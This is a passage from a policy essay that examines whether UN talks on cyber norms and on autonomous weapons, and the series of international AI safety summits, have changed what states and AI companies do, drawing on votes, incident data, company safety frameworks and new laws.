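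How much that gap would matter depends on what the treaty is for. If it is meant to stop the largest armies from using certain weapons, a treaty without them fails from the start and may give them an excuse to leave the talks in Geneva. Singapore's delegate argued in September that an instrument without the states most capable of developing these weapons would hardly be effective. If the treaty is meant to set a standard that shames outsiders and guides everyone else, it could do some good without the largest armies, though the landmine and cluster munitions treaties show how easily such restraint weakens in wartime.

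A second forum would also divide the effort. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but its delegate warned that "fragmenting discussions across multiple forums risks exacerbating divisions". South Korea and India gave similar warnings. Small foreign ministries would have to send the same few experts to two sets of meetings. The two forums might adopt conflicting rules, and members of a strict treaty could later block a weaker protocol in the CCW, as they did over cluster munitions in 2011.

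Supporters of a treaty could reduce these drawbacks by making the move conditional. The Assembly could decide in 2027 to convene a conference in 2029 unless the CCW had adopted a protocol by then. Willing governments would not have to leave the CCW while its mandate ran, and the objectors would face a deadline they could not veto. The threat would work only if enough governments were prepared to carry it out.

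The resolution that won 163 votes in October 2026 asked the CCW to negotiate and did not propose moving the subject elsewhere, so the vote does not show that these governments would negotiate outside the CCW. Even Norway, which led governments out of the CCW over cluster munitions, described it in September as "uniquely well suited" to the task. Some of these governments may have changed their minds on the night of 20 November. Their next regular opportunity to vote for a conference of their own will be the disarmament committee's session in autumn 2027.

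## Do non-binding norms change what states do? The UN cyber talks

If the talks on autonomous weapons produce only a voluntary text in 2028, its value will depend on whether it changes what governments do. The UN cyber talks provide the longest record of whether voluntary norms have this effect, since governments agreed on such norms for cyberspace in 2015. If those norms work, some governments should have stopped doing things they did before, or should at least justify their actions differently.

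### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia began the UN talks in 1998 with a General Assembly resolution on information security, which passed without a vote. Russia hoped the talks would lead to a treaty, while the United States and its allies saw no need for one. The Assembly settled on small groups of governmental experts, who met in private and could report only by consensus. Six groups met between 2004 and 2021, and four agreed on a report.

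| Years | Forum | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 | No report |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 | Short report on threats and cooperation |
| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 | International law applies to cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 | 11 voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | Expert group and open-ended working group | 25; all UN members | Two reports, both reaffirming the norms |
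| 2021–25 | Open-ended working group | All UN members | Directory of contact points; plan for a permanent forum |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All UN members | Agenda for 2026 and 2027 |

The 2013 group, which included the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computer networks. The 2017 group failed because its members could not agree on how that law applies. Cuba's expert objected that references to self-defence and the law of war would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Cuba's delegate made the same objection in July 2026, after nine more years of talks.

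After the 2017 failure, the Assembly created two rival forums. In December 2018 it voted 119 to 46 for Russia's proposal to set up a working group open to all member states, and 138 to 12 for an American proposal to set up another expert group. Many governments voted for both. In 2021 both groups endorsed the same 11 norms, which is some evidence against several governments' fear that parallel talks on autonomous weapons would produce conflicting rules.

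A second open-ended working group finished its work on 11 July 2025 with a consensus report. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) describes how successive drafts lost their references to the law of war, including one to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations. Members had discussed this law in growing detail for years, but they reached agreement partly by deleting disputed text, as in the autonomous weapons talks.

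### What the norms ask of governments

Three of the 11 norms cover what governments should not do, and the rest encourage good practice, such as protecting one's own infrastructure and reporting software flaws.

The norm that governments cite most often concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or impairs its service to the public. A government that deliberately shut down a foreign hospital's computers in peacetime would clearly violate this norm. If it broke into a power company's network and left a hidden way back in, it could argue that it had not damaged anything yet. In 2024, American agencies accused China of preparing for attacks in this way, which China denies.

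The reference to international law also limits the norm. The experts wrote in 2015 that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. On that reading, the infrastructure norm adds little to what states already owed one another, which may help explain why they could all accept it.

Another norm is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. If criminals in one country lock another country's health records and demand a ransom, South Africa's view is that the first country's government must take reasonable steps to stop the attack once it learns of it. Japan considers this a legal obligation. Britain argued in 2021 that states' description of it as a non-binding norm suggested they had not yet accepted it as law. A state can therefore cite a voluntary norm as a reason not to recognise a binding one, whereas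 people who see soft law as a first step expect the opposite.

Another norm is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help. Tonga's delegate told the UN in July 2026 that partners responded quickly after ransomware locked its national health system in 2025. They might have helped without the norm.

### Positions, laws and accusations

In July 2026 the European Union's delegate said more than 100 states had published their views, individually or collectively, on how international law applies in cyberspace. But the African Union's common position covers 55 states and the EU's covers 27, so two documents account for about four-fifths of that number. South Africa and Mexico were still working on national positions. Kiribati had sent three people to the session, and its delegate said the officer who would draft its position "is also the officer who must do everything else", according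 to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

These documents mostly concern binding law, but they are evidence that discussion has led governments to commit themselves publicly. Other states can quote specific wording back to the governments that published it. Estonia published its first position in 2019 and is now reviewing it for the third time.

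Governments have also begun to report how they carry out the norms at home. The EU circulated a paper on its measures before the July session, and Southeast Asian states have agreed on a checklist. Thailand has included the norms in its national cyber security plan, and Brazil says they have guided its policies on critical infrastructure. Canada described a new law requiring banks, telecommunications firms and energy companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

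Much of this might have happened without the norms. Albania, for example, presented its cyber security law as carrying out the norms, but the law also copies an EU directive, and Albania wants to join the EU. Nearly all of the reported measures protect a government's own networks, which it has good reason to do anyway. These measures are not evidence that the government leaves other countries' networks alone.

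The norms have had a more visible effect on how governments accuse one another. In July 2022 hackers shut down many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran that September and broke off diplomatic relations. The United States condemned Iran for disregarding the norm on critical infrastructure and imposed sanctions on its intelligence ministry two days later. Iran denied responsibility. Earlier that year, when the EU blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network used in Ukraine, it said the attack went against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set.

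An accusation of this kind is harder to dismiss if the accused state has endorsed the standard. However, the United States had already sanctioned North Korea in January 2015 over an attack on Sony Pictures, months before the experts agreed on the norms. The norms gave accusers better wording, but governments were willing to punish cyberattacks without them.

The most practical product of the talks is a directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. It lists diplomats and technical officials whom other governments can call during an incident, and more than 100 states have joined. A government that suspects an attack could use it to ask whether the other side knows what is happening before deciding how to respond. Joining takes little effort, though, and states that have joined might not answer in a crisis. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*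 lists turning the directory into a working crisis tool as one of the remaining tasks. Russia also wants to improve it, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association.

### Attacks by states that endorsed the norms

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution calling on all states to be guided by the experts' report and its norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack, a second attack on Ukraine's grid in 2016, and the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, which caused an estimated 10 billion dollars of damage worldwide. Russia denies carrying out these attacks.

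Other governments have faced accusations too. In July 2026 Iran said that the United States and Israel had carried out cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure alongside their military strikes. Israel called Iran's claims "ridiculous and exaggerated". In December 2023, during the war, Ukraine's military intelligence claimed responsibility for a cyberattack on Russia's tax service.

The norms might change how attackers respond to accusations, even if they do not stop attacks. After Ukraine's delegate listed Russian attacks on power and telecommunications networks in the July debate, the Russian delegate called the accusations false and said there was "no more brazen violator" of the norms than Ukraine. He did not argue that such attacks were acceptable. If nobody took the norms seriously, he would have had little reason to invoke them against Ukraine.

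But Russia also denied involvement in the attacks on Estonian websites in 2007, eight years before the norms existed. A government may deny an attack to avoid retaliation or to protect its methods, whatever it thinks of the norms. The norms therefore do little to explain the denials, although they may explain why Russia accused Ukraine of breaking them.

Both sides of the argument over binding law cite this record. Cuba's delegate said the yearly increase in attacks proves that voluntary norms are not enough. Ukraine's delegate answered that the UN Charter is binding and has not prevented Russia from violating it. Her example shows that legal force alone does not ensure compliance. A treaty could still add something, because states comply with many binding rules, and a treaty could include inspections or penalties that the norms lack.

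### Why the incident counts prove little

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, built by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness with colleagues, is one of the main attempts to count cyber operations between states. The researchers search public reports for operations between pairs of rival countries and record who attacked, what the target was and how severe the effects were. An early version listed about 190 incidents from 2000 to 2014, and a later version listed more than 400 from 2000 to 2020.

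The researchers also revised the data for earlier years, and they can count only operations that someone has detected, traced and made public, so the recorded increase may not mean that rivals attacked each other much more often after 2015. Suppose, using invented figures, that states carried out 100 operations a year before the norms and investigators exposed 20 per cent of them. If the number then fell to 60 but investigators exposed half, the recorded total would rise from 20 to 30. Someone reading the dataset would conclude that the norms had failed, although attacks had fallen by 40 per cent.

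Western governments and security companies produce many of the public reports, so Western operations are probably less likely to appear in the data. Operations that a government cancels because of a norm do not appear at all.

There is also no comparison group, because all UN members endorsed the norms at the same time. Comparing the twenty states that wrote the norms with everyone else would not help, because the twenty included most of the leading cyber powers, which would have carried out more operations anyway. Other influences on cyber operations have also changed since 2015. Governments have acquired better tools and connected more of their infrastructure to the internet, and Russia has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

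A promise between two countries is easier to study. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by cyber means to help its companies. FireEye, an American security company, examined 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it believed were based in China or working for China. It found that their activity fell sharply, which looks like a success for a non-binding promise.

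But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and China's leaders were reorganising the armed forces. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The promise, backed by the threat of sanctions, may have helped to keep theft down for a while, but it cannot have started the decline. The case that the UN norms changed behaviour is weaker still, because they cover far more kinds of conduct and no single government stands ready to enforce them.

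### Who wants binding law

In the cyber talks, Russia and many Western governments swap the positions they take on autonomous weapons. Russia wants a binding convention on information security and, with several other states, has submitted an updated outline of one. Most Western governments say existing law is enough and prefer to carry out the voluntary norms.

| State | Autonomous weapons | Cyberspace |
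|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposes a treaty | Wants a treaty |
| Austria | Wants a treaty soon | Wants to apply existing law first |
| Brazil | Wants a treaty soon | Open to binding rules if talks reveal a need |
| Cuba | Wants a treaty | Wants a treaty |
| Israel | Sees no need for a treaty | Sees no need for a treaty |

A government's preference for binding or non-binding rules reveals little about its motive until one asks what the rules would forbid, who could check compliance and who would have to change their behaviour. Russia supports binding rules on cyber attacks and Austria does not, but few people who follow these talks would take that as evidence that Russia is acting in good faith and Austria is not.

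Russia might give up little by signing a cyber treaty. Investigators often need months to trace an attack, and the accused state can dispute their findings. Unless the treaty gave someone the authority to investigate, Russia could sign it and continue to deny attacks. The treaty would also give Russia a forum to promote its broad idea of information security, which covers what people say online as well as what software does. Western governments fear that such a treaty would give states a legal justification for censorship.

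Demanding a treaty can also be a way to avoid existing rules. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights online, reports that Russia and Iran said in March 2023 that states could be held accountable for peacetime attacks on critical infrastructure only under a binding agreement. Negotiating one would take years, and by that argument nobody would be accountable in the meantime. A state that wants to put off accountability can therefore stall by asking for stronger rules than it expects others to accept.

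Iran's delegate argued for a treaty by saying that governments would not have needed to negotiate the recent UN convention against cybercrime if existing law were enough. That convention mainly helps police forces work together against criminals, so it does not prove that the law on states' own conduct has gaps. Still, it shows that governments can write binding rules for this technology when they want to.

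Western governments have also avoided talks that might test their claim. A 2025 draft of the plan for the permanent forum included a separate group on international law. European states and the United States worried that others would use it to propose a treaty, and the next draft omitted it. African governments had argued that such a group would not commit anyone to a particular result. If Western governments were confident that existing law had no gaps, they should have been more willing to let lawyers look for them.

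The small states' objection is easier to believe. Kiribati's delegate said that three years of negotiations on the cybercrime convention had taken "very nearly everything we had to give", and that the country's networks were no better defended at the end. Kiribati wants its officials to be able to understand and apply existing law before it takes on new obligations, which it does not oppose in principle. It has no cyber forces for a treaty to restrict, so it has no obvious hidden reason to delay one.

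Asoke Mukerji, a former Indian ambassador, took an intermediate position at a Digital Watch webinar, suggesting that governments could review the 11 norms and possibly make them binding, one subject at a time. A treaty on a single norm, such as not attacking hospitals, would be easier to judge than a general convention. It would also test both sides, since Russia would have to accept something specific and Western governments could no longer object that the treaty was too broad.

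### The first year of the Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism held its first meeting, on organisational matters, in March 2026. Delegates elected El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair for two years but could not agree on an agenda. Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN’s new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) explains that the draft agenda referred simply to international law. Iran and Russia wanted it to also mention possible gaps and additional binding obligations. The EU saw this as an attempt to renegotiate what members had settled the year before.

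The first working session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. On the first morning, members adopted a compromise agenda that also covers the 2027 session. When López opened the debate on international law two days later, she read out the phrases about gaps and additional obligations. The question of a treaty therefore stays on the agenda of a permanent body that has no mandate to negotiate one.

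Most speakers wanted to carry out the existing norms before writing new ones. Vanuatu's delegate asked what the norms require in practice and "how do we know they are being met?", according to the United Nations transcript. China proposed new norms on data, supply chains and the effects of AI on cyber security. Iran wanted the chair to compile a draft of all the new norms members had suggested. Israel called a binding instrument "premature and counterproductive", and said some states were already ignoring the existing norms.

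The admission of outside experts caused another dispute. EU Cyber Direct reports that objections kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend. López consulted the eight objecting states, but none changed its position. The British delegate regretted that scholars from the University of Exeter were among those kept out. The UN had used the forum's own website that week to post their handbook on writing national legal positions. Italy partly got around the exclusions by including in its speeches some ideas from four organisations that Russia had blocked.

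The Mechanism's two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the group on the skills and institutions countries need to protect it, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries by the UN's disarmament research institute. Many delegations want the groups to work through realistic cases. For example, officials could imagine that ransomware has closed several hospitals, then decide whom to call, what evidence to share and which norms apply. The groups are informal and cannot make decisions, so their recommendations must go to the full membership, which decides by consensus.

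Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July session that cyber security had stood out in her nine years in the job because states regularly reached consensus on it. Supporters of a permanent forum also expect it to save time. The earlier groups spent much of their energy negotiating what would replace them, and small countries can plan better when they know meeting dates years ahead.

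Losing the deadline may be a serious drawback. EU Cyber Direct argues that expiring mandates pushed members of the earlier groups to compromise. The new forum will hold a review conference every five years, starting in 2030, but the conference will decide only how the forum works, not whether it continues. A government that dislikes a proposal in 2027 can therefore wait. However, members can no longer blame a lack of time if they achieve nothing.

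The forum partly fits Dimitrov's description of an empty institution. It can adopt new voluntary norms and discuss binding ones, so its founders did not exclude policy altogether. But Portugal's delegate said that members had deliberately designed it more for carrying out existing norms than for discussing "even more binding instruments". Russia and Cuba may therefore see it as a decoy. Most members, however, say they want help with the norms they have, and a forum that provides it would be useful even if it never produced a treaty.

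### Evidence that could decide the matter

The strongest evidence that the norms change what states do would be records of a government planning an operation, checking it against the norms, and then changing it or calling it off. Several militaries have lawyers review cyber operations in advance, so such records may exist, but intelligence agencies are unlikely to release them soon. Even one former official's account of an attack on a power grid being cancelled because of the norms would be stronger evidence than many more statements of support.

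Researchers could make better use of incident data by comparing kinds of target. If investigators are getting better at exposing attacks, the recorded numbers should rise for all targets. Suppose recorded state attacks on other government systems rose by 60 per cent after 2015 and those on critical infrastructure by only 20 per cent. The difference would suggest the norm had some effect, provided investigators were not missing a larger share of the attacks on infrastructure. If recorded attacks on infrastructure rose faster, it would be hard to argue that the norm was restraining states.

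Governments could also report more about their own conduct. The Netherlands has proposed voluntary reports on how each state carries out the norms. Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the forum collect annual reports on states' legal positions, including each time they invoke the law after a cyber operation. Such a record would show whether governments apply the same standard to their allies as to their rivals. If they cite the norm on critical infrastructure only against their enemies, they are using it more to criticize them than as a rule for all states.

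Each camp's motives would be easier to judge if the other accepted part of its case. Cuba complains that no international body can impartially determine where an attack came from. Western governments could offer to discuss a treaty that created such a body and gave it access to evidence in the accused state. Russia could then show that it wants binding law even when others can check its compliance. In return, Russia could offer to set aside its broader convention for two years while government lawyers examined whether existing law covers a fixed list of cases. If European governments refused, their confidence in existing law would look much less sincere.

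## Do AI summits produce more than declarations?

The AI summits have a weaker base than the UN cyber talks. They have no parent body or permanent secretariat, and nobody authorised them to make law, so it would be unfair to fault them for not producing a treaty. A better test is what outlasted each meeting and whether it would have existed without the summit.

### From safety to impact

Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union warning that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with several companies that states should help test new models before release.

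At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, South Korea and Britain put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe, in time for the next summit. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments. In *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields called it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had joined.

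France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The statement omitted the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France. Many attendees described the meeting as more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026).

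India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first that did not require an invitation. It had 600,000 recorded participants, compared with 100 at Bletchley, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). The United States and China were among 86 countries that signed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI (Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026)). Trustworthy AI was one of its seven themes, alongside others such as skills, energy efficiency and economic growth (CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). Leading companies also made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

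| Summit | Main signatories | Who stayed out | What it promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | China, from the testing agreement only | Testing before release; a scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, at ministerial level | China | Shared risk thresholds; company safety frameworks |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | United States and Britain | General wording |
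| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries | No leading AI power | General wording and voluntary initiatives |

The declarations gained signatures as they became less detailed about dangerous models, but later hosts also invited many more governments, most of which have no company that builds such models.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These are government bodies whose staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain's grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year, before the summit. Japan, South Korea, Canada and others followed with their own institutes.

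In Seoul, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have jointly tested the same models to find out why different teams get different results. This is a small step towards the global trials that the seismologists ran before the nuclear test ban. The British institute has published its testing software for others to use.

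The British and American institutes and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The network changed its name in December.

The testing has continued under the new names. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. CAISI had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under the previous president. So an institution that dates from the Bletchley summit has survived under an administration that rejects global AI governance.

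CAISI has not gained any power over the companies. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but expressly rules out licensing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether CAISI would use the early access in its tests.

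### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a review of research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full report just before Paris and the second just before New Delhi. The review does not recommend policies.

The report has had readers outside the summits. In July 2026, officials and experts met privately to discuss that summer's AI diplomacy, and Tanner and colleagues published a summary without naming the speakers. According to the summary, California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. The report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appears in Chinese AI law.

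If so, the report has given lawmakers in rival countries a common vocabulary, as people who believe in discussion would expect. This could be checked by comparing the texts. It would be harder to show that the report changed which dangers either government worried about, since much of the research it summarises was already public.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific text to come out of the AI summits. A company that signs promises to publish a safety framework explaining how it will test its models for severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it cannot keep a model's risk below that level, it promises "not to develop or deploy" the model.

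For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers, and test again. If the filters were too easy to get around, it would have to withhold the model. The company writes the limit, runs the tests and judges the result, so much depends on how clearly it commits beforehand.

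Four more companies joined the original sixteen. The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how many had done so by December 2025:

| Published | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
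| Something narrower | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as failures, which brings its total to eight broken promises out of twenty. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Inflection and 01.AI have a partial excuse, because both have largely stopped building frontier models.

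Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit began, so the summit does not account for all twelve. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris meeting, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how companies manage AI risks. A company scored zero for a practice it did not mention and up to 100 per cent for one it described in full. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

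Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero for having a way to find dangers nobody had thought of. Seven scored zero on internal audits.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Because a competitor has already committed to each of these practices, companies can hardly call them impossible.

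The Seoul commitments are much less demanding than the 65 criteria, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments. The criteria come from a risk management model that SaferAI has promoted. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Their study covers only what the documents say, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies do what they have written. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. In one known lapse, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on its test results, although its draft framework had promised to share them. xAI also removed the draft's specific limits on dangerous abilities from the final version in August 2025. Stelling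 and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the limits on hacking skills.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. The February 2026 version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. Some revisions are sensible because companies learn more about the risks, but few companies explain their changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether they improve the framework or weaken it.

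### From promises to law

Bengio welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said governments would have to back them up with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Several governments have since done so.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code also adopts the central promise from Seoul by allowing a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, signed the code. Meta had published its framework but refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

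A California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their frameworks since January 2026. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws partly meet the test for soft law as a first step. They repeat the main idea of the commitments and add penalties, deadlines and outside checks. But California's law has a weakness that comes from its voluntary origins, because a company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

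Seoul's influence on the laws is also uncertain. A California state senator introduced a bill requiring written safety plans in February 2024, three months before the summit. The governor vetoed it that September, but the bill shows that legislators could take the idea directly from companies that already had such plans. Seoul probably made the next bill easier to pass, because by 2025 most of the companies the bill would cover had published a framework and could no longer argue that writing one was impractical.

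### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has set up a separate process that does have a mandate. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) excludes military AI from the scope of both, so neither can take up autonomous weapons.

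The panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It writes an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would make their evidence look political.

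The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its chairs was Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who also leads the UN's new cyber forum. The UN says on the event's website that the Dialogue is "not a negotiating forum" and ends only with a summary by its chairs. It presents this as a strength because countries can take part without the constraints of formal negotiation.

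The meeting therefore could not decide anything about AI. The chairs saw agreement emerging on four points, among them that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks, that many countries lack the means to develop or govern it, and that children need protection. Few governments would dispute any of these. Civil society groups had wanted the summary to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases the threat from weapons of mass destruction, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points contain no bans. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab hoped the UN would produce measurable indicators and address whether global norms should be binding, but the UN has yet to do either.

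A more modest proposal from Costa Rica may achieve more. It calls for countries to adopt common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports this kind of technical work, partly because governments can do it while the great powers disagree, but concedes that such work cannot bind the United States or China.

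The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a slightly stronger task. Its chairs are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. That will be the first time in this process that governments have to agree on any wording about AI itself. The result will go to a General Assembly review in the session that begins in September 2027, and that review may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

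### Plans for Geneva

The next summit in the original series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's priorities as using AI for prosperity and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of the preparations.

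BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, said when announcing the venue in February 2026 that the summit would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted rules. The plan his government published in August, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), aims instead for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" and mentions neither international law nor common rules. Broad aims are normal ten months before a summit, and the Swiss say they want to leave room for new developments. Still, the change is in the same direction as in Paris and New Delhi.

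The Swiss government seems to have noticed the complaints about corporate influence. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no control over the agenda or the political results. A series of public consultations will come first. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) surveyed what people wanted from the summit and found repeated calls to explain who chooses the participants and how their suggestions affect the outcome. Gerhard Andrey, a Swiss member of parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

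### Institutions, cover or lost purpose

There is good evidence that the summits built institutions. Three years after Bletchley, governments still test models and publish a joint scientific report, and several laws now require the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. All of this began at the first two summits, and Paris and New Delhi have not yet produced anything comparable on safety.

This is why others say the summits lost their purpose when the hosts turned to investment. At the New Delhi summit, chief executives of large technology companies were prominent, while the organisers put a panel with several well-known critics in a distant room for the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo observe that people working on AI safety and ethics increasingly meet at side events instead. The ministers' promise on risk thresholds also seems to have lapsed without anyone having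 to explain why.

India's shift away from safety is a loss of purpose only if safety was the purpose. In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. India may have given a larger group of governments what they wanted. A summit series without a mandate cannot hold a new host to the old agenda, which would be a problem even if every host were sincere.

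The most serious charge against the summits is that they gave governments and companies an excuse to avoid regulation. But EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit, and three American states have since passed laws on frontier models. The summits did not prevent these laws, but they could still have delayed laws elsewhere, so it matters whether anyone used them for that purpose.

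### Did anyone use a summit to argue against law?

Governments have argued against regulation at the summits. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and criticised European rules on privacy and online platforms. The same day, the European Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. His speech cannot have caused this, because officials must have prepared the programme beforehand. A year later, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in his New Delhi speech.

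Neither speech fits the charge of stalling, because Vance and Kratsios said openly that they did not want the rules, and neither man offered the summits as a substitute for them.

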